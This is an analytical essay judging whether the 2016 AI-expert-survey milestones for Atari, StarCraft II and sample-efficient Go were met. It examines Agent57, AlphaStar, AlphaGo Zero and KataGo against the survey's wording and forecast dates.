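Grace considered Agent57's result in *Atari early*, within weeks of the announcement. She asked whether DeepMind had beaten professional testers, whether it had done so without game-specific knowledge, whether 57 games could represent all Atari games, and whether the result had any other problems.

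Grace found clear evidence that the human opponents were professional testers for 49 games, the ones DeepMind had used for DQN. The source of the human baseline for the other eight was less clear, but she assumed it met a similar standard. She also suspected that the testers were not top players, since a quick search turned up higher scores online.

Toromanoff and colleagues found human world records for 58 Atari games and put them on the usual scale, where the tester scores 100%. The median record was about 4,400%, more than twice Agent57's median, although the two sets of games differ slightly. Rainbow, one of the best programs of the time, beat the record in three games at most, and in none when play stopped after five minutes. *Atari early* appeared a few months after this work. Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the baseline may understate what humans can do.

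Other researchers have since argued for a higher standard. *GDI* (2021) proposes scoring programs against world records, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that programs are still far from superhuman on these games. That is a fair criticism of the word "superhuman", but the survey asked about professional testers, and the organisers' 47% figure for DQN is also based on the tester's scores. Someone who understood that phrase as the organisers did would have had those scores in mind, however modest they were.

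### What counts as game-specific knowledge

DeepMind trained Agent57 with the same learning method and settings for all 57 games. It had none of the human demonstrations or hand-written game descriptions that earlier programs had used to get through the hardest games. Grace concluded that Agent57 had no game-specific knowledge in any likely sense of the phrase, though she said she did not know the technical details well.

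The requirement to use no game-specific knowledge excludes some other successes. The program Go-Explore also reached human level across the benchmark, but Kapturowski and colleagues point out that it simplified the screen in a way that was highly specific to Atari.

Smaller forms of help are harder to classify. Toromanoff and colleagues object to telling a program during training when it has lost a life, and to removing joystick actions that do nothing in a particular game. They tested Rainbow without either kind of help and with some of its actions randomly repeated, and its median score fell from 4.2% of the human record to 2.6%. But a human player can see the remaining lives on the screen and quickly notices which buttons do nothing, so it would be strange if such information alone disqualified a program.

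A more basic objection is that DeepMind trained Agent57 from scratch on each game, producing 57 separate networks, each able to play only one game. But the milestone's wording doesn't require a single network, and the survey described DQN as one system even though DeepMind had also trained it separately for each game.

By 2022, a single network could also play many of the games well. DeepMind's Gato (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022) learned by imitating recordings of other programs. The general version, which could also caption images and control a robot arm, beat the human baseline on 23 Atari games. A version trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51. In the other seven games, the programs it imitated were below human level. Recordings of Agent57 would not have had that weakness, so a lab could probably have used them to train one network for all 57 games.

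### Do 57 games stand for all of them?

There are hundreds of Atari 2600 games, and Agent57 played only the 57 in the standard benchmark. Grace thought many respondents probably had that benchmark in mind. She also argued that success on it made success on the other games likely, because of how researchers had chosen the benchmark games.

"The Arcade Learning Environment" started from the 381 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. It kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, worked in the software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed, then drew 50 of them at random. The benchmark adds five games used for development and two from another source.

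If six of the 123 eligible games were too hard for Agent57, a random draw of 50 would miss all six only about 4% of the time. Agent57's perfect record on a random sample of 50 would therefore suggest that it could beat the tester on nearly all of the other 73 games.

This calculation assumes the developers had not adapted their methods to the sample, but they had worked on these same games for years. DeepMind added long horizons partly because earlier programs failed at Skiing, and it worked on exploration because those programs failed at games like Montezuma's Revenge. Other games may contain difficulties that nobody has had a reason to solve. R2D2 and MuZero each failed on about one benchmark game in ten. At that rate, Agent57 would fail on about seven of the other eligible games.

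The lab would then have up to a year to fix those failures, and Grace thought the remaining games were unlikely to take longer. A rich lab could afford the computing. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow on one game in about a week on one graphics processor, so training it on all 381 games would take about a week on 381 processors. MEME needs more computing, but still an amount a rich lab could afford. It is harder to predict how long any new ideas would take, and the last handful of benchmark games had occupied researchers for five years after DQN.

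Grace's conclusion is still more likely than not to be right, because the 57 games are varied and two versions of the same design beat them all. But it is an extrapolation, since DeepMind tested neither Agent57 nor MEME on the hundreds of games outside the benchmark.

### Was the comparison fair?

Grace knew of no other flaw in the result, but suggested waiting a few weeks to see whether one emerged. One possible problem is that the tester's attempts ended after five minutes, while most researchers let their programs play for up to 30. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a program that never dies scores roughly in proportion to the time allowed. In 30 minutes, such a program could therefore score six times as much as the tester while playing exactly as well.

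Extra time probably doesn't explain Agent57's success. Its normalised score was above 600% on about 70% of the games, so it would still beat the testers on those games even if its normalised scores were six times too high. Extra time also doesn't help in Skiing, where slower runs score worse.

Badia and colleagues also reported the highest average that Agent57 reached at any point in training, which favours lucky moments. They reduced this bias by averaging across 50 games at a time and across six separate training runs. It could still matter in the closest contests, most obviously Skiing, where at most eight percentage points separate the tester from a perfect run.

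### Verdict

Grace judged it "more likely than not" that the task was feasible by April 2020. Two later assessments disagree. Levermore's table in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* marks the task as unmet in February 2023. His article doesn't explain this verdict, because he put his justifications in a separate appendix. Because he counted only public results, a literal reading of "all Atari games" would have been enough to rule out Agent57.

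Alexander also marked the milestone as unmet and gave no reason. His table describes it as beating "the best human Atari players", a much harder task than the one in the survey. The world records suggest that Agent57 would fail at that task in many games, but they don't show that it failed to beat professional testers.

Agent57 did not meet the milestone on a strict reading, because nobody has seen it play most Atari games. On a lenient reading it did, and the forecast was far too late. Agent57 came out in March 2020, more than six years before the 50% date in both forms of the question and five years before the aggregate median. That was also more than a year before the date by which respondents gave the milestone a 10% chance, although only 19 people answered that form of the question. The task may have become feasible even earlier, since DeepMind had published R2D2 in 2018 and needed only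 to add exploration and a way of choosing among policies.

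## StarCraft II: beating the best players from a video of the screen

To meet the StarCraft II milestone, a program had to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". Respondents given the fixed-probability form expected an even chance of success by mid-2021. By then, DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals and reached the top league of the game's official online rankings. But AlphaStar had never played from a video, and its final ratings were below those of the best players.

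In StarCraft II, two players fight a war in real time. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings, soldiers and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have their own units and buildings, and most professionals specialise in one. The screen shows only part of the map, so players have to keep moving the camera. They can see enemy units only when one of their own units is close enough.

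In November 2016, after respondents had answered the survey, DeepMind announced that it would work on StarCraft II (Korzekwa 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). Two years later, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, still thought it was too early for a public match, but within six weeks AlphaStar had won its first games against a professional.

### What AlphaStar sees and does

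AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with details such as their position and health, and a coarse map of the terrain. A neural network combines this with a memory of the game so far and selects, one at a time, what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation. The program sends the action straight to the game, without a mouse or keyboard.

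Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Nature, October 2019) that AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A typical game lasts ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and the program learns whether it won only at the end. Trial and error alone would be hopeless. To discover that aircraft are useful, for example, a program would have to find by chance the long series of commands that builds them, and then use them well. If it built them but used them badly, it would lose more often and learn to avoid them.

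### Learning from human games

DeepMind therefore started with imitation. The network learned to predict the players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, all played by people in the top 22% of the rankings. The researchers then refined it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, roughly professional level. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was already better than 84% of human players.

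The team kept using human games after that. They summarised the player's strategy in each recording, including the first 20 units and buildings. In some of its later training games, AlphaStar received extra reward for following one of these summaries, so it kept practising openings it might otherwise have dropped. The team also penalised it for straying far from the choices it had learned by imitation.

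The milestone allows the use of human data, and a smaller experiment showed how much that data helped AlphaStar. On the team's internal scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418. A version of AlphaStar trained without human data reached only 149, while one that used human data in all these ways reached 1,540.

### Why plain self-play goes in circles

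After the imitation stage, AlphaStar improved by playing against other versions of itself. The simplest form of self-play works badly in StarCraft because no single strategy beats all the others. DeepMind's announcement of its October results, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares three Protoss units to Rock-Paper-Scissors. Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat Void Rays, and Void Rays beat Immortals, which can't shoot at aircraft.

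Suppose a program relies on Stalkers. A copy that trains against it learns to build Immortals, the next copy learns to build Void Rays, and the one after that goes back to Stalkers. Each version beats the one before it, but the program is no better than when it started, because it keeps forgetting how to beat strategies it hasn't faced for a while.

The poker programs avoided this by averaging all the strategies they had used in training. A related method, fictitious self-play, has the program play against all its earlier versions instead of just the latest one. DeepMind found that this wasn't enough for StarCraft, since the program wasted many games on old opponents that it already beat almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore made difficult opponents more likely. If an agent wins a share w of its games against an old opponent B, the chance that it plays B next is

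P(B) = (1 − w)ᵖ / (sum of the same quantity over all candidate opponents)

where p sets how strongly the method favours difficult opponents. Take an agent that wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three old opponents, and let p be 2. The three quantities are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays the first opponent about 1% of the time, the second 28% and the third 71%. Under ordinary fictitious self-play, each would get a third of the games.

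In another of the smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared plain self-play with an equal mixture of self-play and this method. The resulting agents were almost equally strong (1,519 and 1,540 on the internal scale), but the one trained by plain self-play forgot more of what it had learned. Its win rate against whichever of its past versions gave it the most trouble averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

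### The league

Even an agent that remembers all its old opponents may have a weakness that none of them found. DeepMind therefore trained other agents to look for such weaknesses, and called the whole group a league. The league had 12 agents in training at any time, and a frozen copy of each one regularly joined it as a permanent opponent.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to the imitation stage |
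|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past players that have become or may become a problem (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | The main agents only | Each time a copy joins the league |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players | A quarter of the times that a copy joins |

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. A copy of it joins the league once it beats its targets in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. The main agents then have to learn to beat that copy. After a restart, the exploiter often finds a different strategy.

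At the end of training, the researchers looked for sets of three players in which A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A. They found around 3 million such cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. Later main agents mostly beat earlier ones, so the league had largely prevented such cycles among them.

Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, known as TPUs, and played 16,000 games at once. Together they used 384 chips, far more computing than Pluribus had needed.

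### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against humans in four settings. In all of them, the program received the list of units instead of a picture.

| Test | Opponents | View of the map | Limit on actions | Result for AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO | Whole map | Loose | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | MaNa | Whole map | Loose | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | Through a camera | Loose | Lost 0–1 |
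| From July 2019 | Players on the European server | Through a camera | 22 per five seconds | Rated above 99.8% of players |

According to Jones in *DeepMind's AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder*, Dario "TLO" Wünsch was 42nd in the world at the end of 2018. But he normally played Zerg, and AlphaStar could then play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was a more serious test because he specialised in Protoss. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an earlier post with the same title, counts him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

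DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. That day MaNa also played a live game against a new version, which had to move a camera around the map and could see details only of what was in view. MaNa won. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, gave the professionals' record as one win in 11 games.

Korzekwa, who worked at AI Impacts, suggested three explanations for the loss. The program may have struggled to use the camera, it may have had too little training (seven days, half as much as the versions that had beaten MaNa), or MaNa may have found a flaw that the earlier versions shared. He thought the first two mattered most, but could not rule out the third. In the December matches, TLO and MaNa had faced a different agent in every game, so neither could learn one agent's habits and exploit them.

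The ten wins were also controversial because of AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute and MaNa 390, and concluded that the program had won through better decisions rather than speed. Korzekwa examined the recordings and found that the averages were misleading. In their second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, but this was early on, while he was flicking between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar peaked at 495 in the middle of a battle, and most of those actions helped it win the fight.

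In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a human giving more than about 450 useful combat commands per minute. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for at least five seconds on six occasions. Korzekwa concluded that the program had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. The survey's wording sets no limit on speed, so superhuman clicking would not disqualify a program. The whole-map view is a bigger problem, because a program that sees only a video of the screen has to move the camera as a human does.

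### Grandmaster on the online rankings

For its next test, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, where the game's maker, Blizzard, matches players of similar strength. The program could now play all three races, and it used the game's camera. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on the race, while humans averaged between 234 and 317. TLO, who had helped set the limits and co-authored the paper, said the program's control no longer felt superhuman.

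AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the program. Its final version played 30 games with each of the three races and was rated at Grandmaster level with all of them. Grandmaster is the highest of the seven leagues and is reserved for the top 200 players in each region.

The ratings also make it possible to estimate how AlphaStar would have done against a stronger opponent. Blizzard's system treats the chance of winning as approximately

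P(win) = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the ratings are equal. TLO's own Battle.net rating averaged 6,336 over his 200 most recent games.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Estimated chance of beating a player with TLO's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

On these figures, AlphaStar, with its best race, had a slightly less than even chance of beating a player who had been 42nd in the world, and its chances against a champion would have been lower. The estimates are rough, because a rating based on thirty games against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 130 points. AlphaStar's Protoss play could have been somewhat better or worse than TLO's, but it is very unlikely that all three races were at champion level.

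A player ranked above 99.8% of the European server's roughly 90,000 ranked players could still have about 180 players ahead of them. Many of the world's strongest players were also elsewhere, since South Koreans had won every world championship until Joona "Serral" Sotala of Finland won in 2018.

One-off anonymous games may also have made AlphaStar look stronger than it was. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how well it would cope with an opponent who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. Players who thought they had met it online reported some strange mistakes. In recordings that Korzekwa watched, the player suspected of being AlphaStar trapped its own units inside its base with buildings and didn't change tactics when its plan wasn't working. MaNa praised the new version but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

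### Who are "the best human players"?

Levermore originally counted the StarCraft milestone as met. In a comment on his article, Alexander objected that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that he had heard of no further progress since 2019. Alexander accepted that an AI might be able to beat the champions after a year of concerted effort, but considered that speculative.

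Levermore replied that "the best human players" could mean professionals in general, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time, or the very best ones. He decided that the phrase probably meant the very best, and in March 2023 he changed his verdict to unmet. This second interpretation is more natural, because if the organisers had meant any professional, they could have used that word, as they did for the Atari milestone.

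Levermore also mentioned some informal games against Serral, in which AlphaStar apparently won two out of three while Serral played under heavy restrictions. *Take That, Humans!* reports that DeepMind let visitors play AlphaStar at Blizzard's BlizzCon convention in November 2019, but Levermore's information came partly from a Reddit discussion, and neither of DeepMind's announcements nor the Nature paper covers any games against Serral. Even if the score is right, it is weak evidence that AlphaStar met the 50% condition against one of the best players in the world, because Serral was restricted and a player of exactly equal strength would win at least two games out of three half of the time.

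### Would a faster AlphaStar have beaten them?

Another reader in the exchange thought either verdict was reasonable. He pointed out that DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down "because computers that can beat humans by being fast are boring", and saw no reason a program without such limits could not beat the best players. A lab could then train a separate vision system to convert the screen image into the list of units that AlphaStar needs.

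The December matches support the first part of his argument. With looser limits, AlphaStar won all five games against a leading Protoss specialist after only two weeks of league training. *Take That, Humans!* says that version had no limit on its actions, but according to Vinyals and colleagues it was just less restricted than the later one. A program with no limit might have been even faster.

Speed alone had never been enough to beat the best players, however. Earlier StarCraft programs could issue tens of thousands of commands per minute and still lost to good amateurs. Vinyals and colleagues were also surprised to find that AlphaStar became weaker when they raised its action limit during training. They suspected that the faster agents spent their time perfecting small battles instead of learning a variety of strategies.

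That finding suggests that a lab couldn't count on winning just by removing the limit. But the experiment used short training runs on one map with one race, and it measured strength against other programs. Humans can't match a machine's control in battle, so extra speed probably helps more against them than against other programs. A lab could also train an agent under the normal limit, so that it learned a range of strategies, and then relax the limit. One of these approaches would probably have produced a program able to win half of its games against the champions, though DeepMind never demonstrated this.

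### Reading the game from a picture

AlphaStar clearly fails the third condition. Korzekwa concluded in September 2019 that the survey's forecast had not yet resolved, because the milestone specifies a program that receives only a video. He didn't know how hard it would be to add the ability to play from video, but people with more expertise in machine learning had given him the impression that it was within reach.

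The difficulty depends partly on what "given" means. Levermore took it to limit what the program can use while playing, but not in training. A lab could then train AlphaStar on lists of units as before and attach a vision system only for the matches. The vision system would have plenty of training examples, since the game can produce both a picture and the matching list of units from the same recording. If the program also had to learn from video, the lab would need to generate and process pictures for a huge number of simultaneous games, which would take much more computing.

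Besides recognising units, the vision system would have to make up for information that the screen doesn't show. AlphaStar's list includes units hidden behind others in crowded battles, along with facts that a human has to infer or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit can fire again. Professionals manage without this information, so a program could too, but it would probably play somewhat worse at first. Performance fell when Vinyals and colleagues switched from a view of the whole map to a camera, which removes much less information than switching to video would.

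In early 2019, Korzekwa had also asked 20 friends and colleagues when they expected to see a program that used only the pixels on the screen, acted at human speed and was clearly better than the best players. Their median answer was two years. This task is harder than the milestone because it limits the program's speed and requires clear superiority.

### Programs since 2019

DeepMind had little reason to try to make AlphaStar much stronger. After the Nature paper, David Silver, who co-led the team with Vinyals, indicated that the lab might stop there. So the lack of a better version from DeepMind is only weak evidence that one would have been hard to build.

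Researchers outside DeepMind also got the general approach to work. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a program trained in a league for 57 days. Near the end of training, it won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmaster players, one of them ranked in the top 50 of his region. All the games were Zerg against Zerg, and the humans played over a remote connection. The player who beat it said it was poor at handling several things at once. This is a strong result for a smaller project, though neither opponent was a champion.

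AlphaStar was still the standard reference point for StarCraft II in 2025. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) presents AlphaStar's 2019 results as the milestone in the game and describes other projects as making additional contributions. If a program had beaten the world's best players from a video of the screen, the review would probably have presented that result as the milestone instead.

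### A question that AlphaStar did settle

The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users a similar question, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*. Its criteria were much easier to meet, because the AI did not have to beat the best players or play from a video. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced its wins over TLO and MaNa.

The 258 forecasters' median date was August 2019, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 29 January 2019 to July 2020. The announcement came just before that range began, so even people following the subject closely were slightly surprised. In August 2017, David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran StarCraft tournaments for programs, had estimated that a program would take five years to beat a human, but it took 16 months.

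### Verdict

On the strict reading, AlphaStar did not meet the milestone. It never played from a video of the screen, and its published results don't include a match against the very best players. Unless a less prominent program has succeeded since, the milestone is late by every forecast in the survey, since the 50% date passed in mid-2021 and the 90% date in mid-2026.

On the lenient reading, the milestone was probably met in 2019, about two years before the 50% date. AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0 at the end of 2018, and under the survey's terms a well-funded lab would have had another year to add a vision system and make the program stronger or faster. This judgment is less certain than the one for poker, because the lab would have had to improve AlphaStar while giving it less information.

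## Go: beating the best players after only a human lifetime of games

The Go milestone was to beat the best players while "training only on as many games" as those players had played. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, so the open question was how few games a program needed to reach that level. The organisers estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It trained on 4.9 million games against itself, about 98 times the organisers' estimate for Lee.

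The figure of 50,000 games is a rough estimate, equal to five or six games a day for 25 years. Halving or doubling it would not change the verdict, because the programs missed the target by much more than a factor of two. The task is harder than the one that inspired it in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which was to reach professional strength with that many games.

Soon after the survey, Go programs were strong enough to beat the best players. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It also beat Ke Jie, the world number one (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

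### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced AlphaGo's policy and value networks with a single network that starts from random settings. It takes in the position of the stones and the recent moves, and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

Training repeats the following cycle:

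1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. It evaluates each new position with the network alone, without playing out the rest of the game.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.
3. When the game ends, it labels every position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. It adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and the values come closer to the results.
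5. Every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

Within a simulation, the program follows the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found after that move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of visits so far, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as visits to a move accumulate. The search therefore begins with the moves that the network rates highly and shifts towards those that turn out well.

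The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes by itself. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the third leads to much better positions. The search might visit them 400, 200 and 1,000 times, or 25%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the total. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those percentages, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find even better moves.

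Apart from a small penalty that discourages large network weights, training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

where π(a) is the search's share for each move and p(a) is the network's probability. The first part is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

### How many games each level took

DeepMind's first training run lasted three days. Silver and colleagues describe the program's progress in hours. If the program played at a steady rate, those hours give a rough count of the games it had played at each stage.

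| Hours of training | Games played (estimate) | Multiple of 50,000 | Level of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200,000 | 4 | Chases captures, much like a human beginner |
| 19 | 1.3 million | 26 | Shows the fundamentals of attack, defence and territory |
| 24 | 1.6 million | 33 | Has overtaken a similar program trained on human games |
| 36 | 2.5 million | 49 | Stronger than the version that beat Lee |
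| 72 | 4.9 million | 98 | Beats that version 100–0 |

After roughly four times as many games as Lee had played in his life, AlphaGo Zero still played like a beginner. It was also slow to understand "ladders", chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, and a teacher can explain one in a minute, but AlphaGo Zero had to work them out from wins and losses.

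DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, during which it played 29 million games, or 580 times Lee's total. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. On this scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

The milestone required learning from few games, whereas AlphaGo Zero's striking advance was learning without human examples. These goals can conflict, because a program trained without human games has to rediscover what they contain by playing more games of its own. The human-trained program in the table played better early on, and AlphaGo Zero needed up to 1.6 million games to overtake it.

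Even so, the number of games fell by a factor of about 20 in the 19 months between the match against Lee and the announcement of AlphaGo Zero. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached 50,000 in early 2020, well before any of the survey's 50% dates.

### Less computing, but millions of games

In December 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind wanted a method that worked in several games, and limiting the number of practice games was not a priority. In chess, AlphaZero needed about 20 million games to become superhuman and played about 44 million in all, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*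 (2025).

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, the best-known attempt to reduce the computing that this kind of training needs. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. That was about 1.4 processor-years of work, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 that ELF used. But KataGo still played 4.2 million games, which is 84 times Lee's total and only 14% fewer than AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Some of KataGo's games were on smaller boards, so the count slightly overstates its practice at full-size Go.

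One of Wu's techniques shows why reducing computing is different from reducing the number of games. Each finished game gives the network only one result for learning who was winning, so it helps to finish many games. At the start of training, KataGo therefore searched up to 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and only 100 on the rest, and it learned to choose moves only from the full searches. This reduced the average search from 600 positions to 225, which allows more than twice as many games for the same computing. Someone limited to 50,000 games would instead want to search longer on every move.

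Other techniques help KataGo learn more from each game. Besides the winner, it learns to predict the final score and which player will own each of the board's 361 points. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership results show where the mistake was, which the loss alone would not. In a shorter test, KataGo took about 65% longer to reach the same strength without these predictions. KataGo also receives some information about Go directly, including which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. The milestone permits this because, unlike the Atari milestones, it does not exclude game-specific knowledge.

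Each of the shorter tests ran for about two days and reached a strength that Wu calls similar to that of human professionals. At the main run's average pace, two days would produce about 440,000 games, or nine times Lee's total. The real number was probably higher, because KataGo uses smaller and faster networks at the start. Wu also says that several people trained programs to strong or top amateur level in a few days on a single processor. At the average pace, one processor would play about 8,000 games a day, so some of those programs might not have needed many more than 50,000 games. But Wu doesn't give their game counts, and top amateurs are much weaker than the best players in the world.

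KataGo's developers later used its greater efficiency to make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that training its later networks took more than 15,000 processor-days, about 29 times the original run. The same paper says KataGo improved both sample and computing efficiency by "several orders of magnitude" over earlier programs such as ELF. Wu estimates a 50-fold reduction in computing, and his game count does not suggest a comparable reduction in the number of games.

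Researchers were still looking for more efficient forms of self-play in 2026. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites earlier work by Trudeau and Bowling, who found that programs learn less about important positions deep in the game if they always start from the opening position. One remedy is to start some games from stored positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this and other ways to reuse or better select experience, but still names KataGo as its closest practical precedent. This suggests that no later program had replaced KataGo as the standard example of efficient self-play, though it is weak evidence about Go because the paper is about chess and focuses mainly on limited computing power.

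### What counts as a training game

The counts so far include only complete games a program played against itself. The milestone's wording could support a stricter or more generous count.

The positions that a program explores while searching probably don't count towards the limit. Human players also imagine sequences of moves, and nobody would add those to Lee's 50,000 games. The organisers' figure of a hundred million games for AlphaGo covers only self-play, even though AlphaGo's search often played positions out to the end of the game. If search did count, a program could play only about 31 games before reaching the limit, because at 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero examines about 320,000 positions in a 200-move game, as many as 1,600 such games contain.

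It is less clear whether human game records should count toward the limit. A program that learns from a record is training on a game, and AlphaGo's 160,000 human games would be about three times the limit before any self-play. But the limit is based on how many games the best players have played, and those players have also studied many games by other people. Lake and colleagues wanted a program to have the same "amount and kind of training" as a human champion, and they include instruction and watching others among the ways people learn Go. A fair comparison would therefore let a program study some records without counting them, but not millions, since no human could study that many.

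This choice matters more than any other. If a lab could study any number of human game records without counting them toward the 50,000 games, it could start with a program like the human-trained one that AlphaGo Zero took up to 1.6 million games to overtake, then use all 50,000 games to improve it. The program would still need to get much stronger, because AlphaGo also started from human games and then played tens of millions more before it faced Lee.

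A third question is whether a perfect simulator gives the program an unfair advantage. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. They also built in the knowledge that rotated and reflected positions are equivalent, so each position can provide eight training examples. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between humans and AI, objects that the program, unlike humans, cannot learn the rules or the idea of tree search. That is a reasonable criticism of the claim that it learned from nothing, but human players also learn the rules before their first game, and the milestone limits only the number of games. To avoid the objection, a lab could use a program like MuZero, which learns its own model of the game.

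Finally, the wording doesn't mention training on anything other than Go. The milestone for unfamiliar computer games explicitly allows a system to train on other games, but here the organisers may have intended to forbid it or may never have considered it. Reading books about Go seems fair, since professionals do the same. Other kinds of preparation would defeat the purpose. For example, a lab could play ten million games on an 18 × 18 board and only 50,000 on the standard 19 × 19 one, or train a new network on 50,000 games between copies of KataGo. In the second case, the new program would be learning from one that had already played millions of games, so those games should count too.

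### Could a lab manage with 50,000 games?

DeepMind never tried to keep AlphaGo Zero's game count low. During the three-day run, the network trained on about 1.4 billion positions, or 290 for each game played. A typical game has not many fewer moves than that, so most positions were used only once or twice. AlphaGo Zero also played 25,000 games with each version of the network before considering a replacement. At that rate, 50,000 games would cover only two of the nearly 200 rounds in the run.

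A lab trying to meet the milestone could reuse each game many times in training, search much longer before every move, and give the program more time in its matches. AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 without search, slightly below the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Search added more than 2,100 points. A much weaker network, trained on fewer games, might therefore still beat a champion with enough computing power.

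A network trained on a small set of games can overfit, memorizing the games instead of learning general lessons from them. Wu encountered this when he tested a version of KataGo that searched 600 positions on every turn. It produced fewer games, and in an informal trial the network overfitted so badly that he had to let it draw on a larger stock of past positions. Silver and colleagues guarded against the same problem when they trained a network on human games, giving the prediction of the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight. With 50,000 games, a program has only 50,000 results from which to learn how to judge a position, and replaying the games doesn't produce new results.

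Labs also have little reason to train a Go program on so few games, because they can make a program stronger by generating more self-play games, which takes only computing time. The lack of a successful program is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than if several labs had tried and failed. But the StarCraft and Atari milestones required labs to extend results that already nearly met the milestones' wording, while this one would require a lab to cut the number of games by a factor of about 50. Nothing in the published results makes it likely that a lab could do so within a year.

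### Verdict

The milestone remains unmet on the strict reading, unless a less well-known program has done far better than KataGo. Levermore also marked it as unmet in early 2023. It probably remains unmet on the lenient reading too, but this is less certain because no lab is known to have seriously tried to meet it. Leaving human game records out of the count would narrow the gap, but even with the help of those records, none of the programs described here came close to needing as few as 50,000 games of its own.

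Whether the forecast was wrong depends on which figure is used. Respondents given the fixed-probability form gave the milestone an even chance of being reached by the end of 2024, and that date has passed without it, so they look slightly too optimistic. They did not give it a 90% chance until late 2035, and a straight line between the two dates puts the probability at about 55% by mid-2026, which leaves a 45% chance of it not being reached by then.

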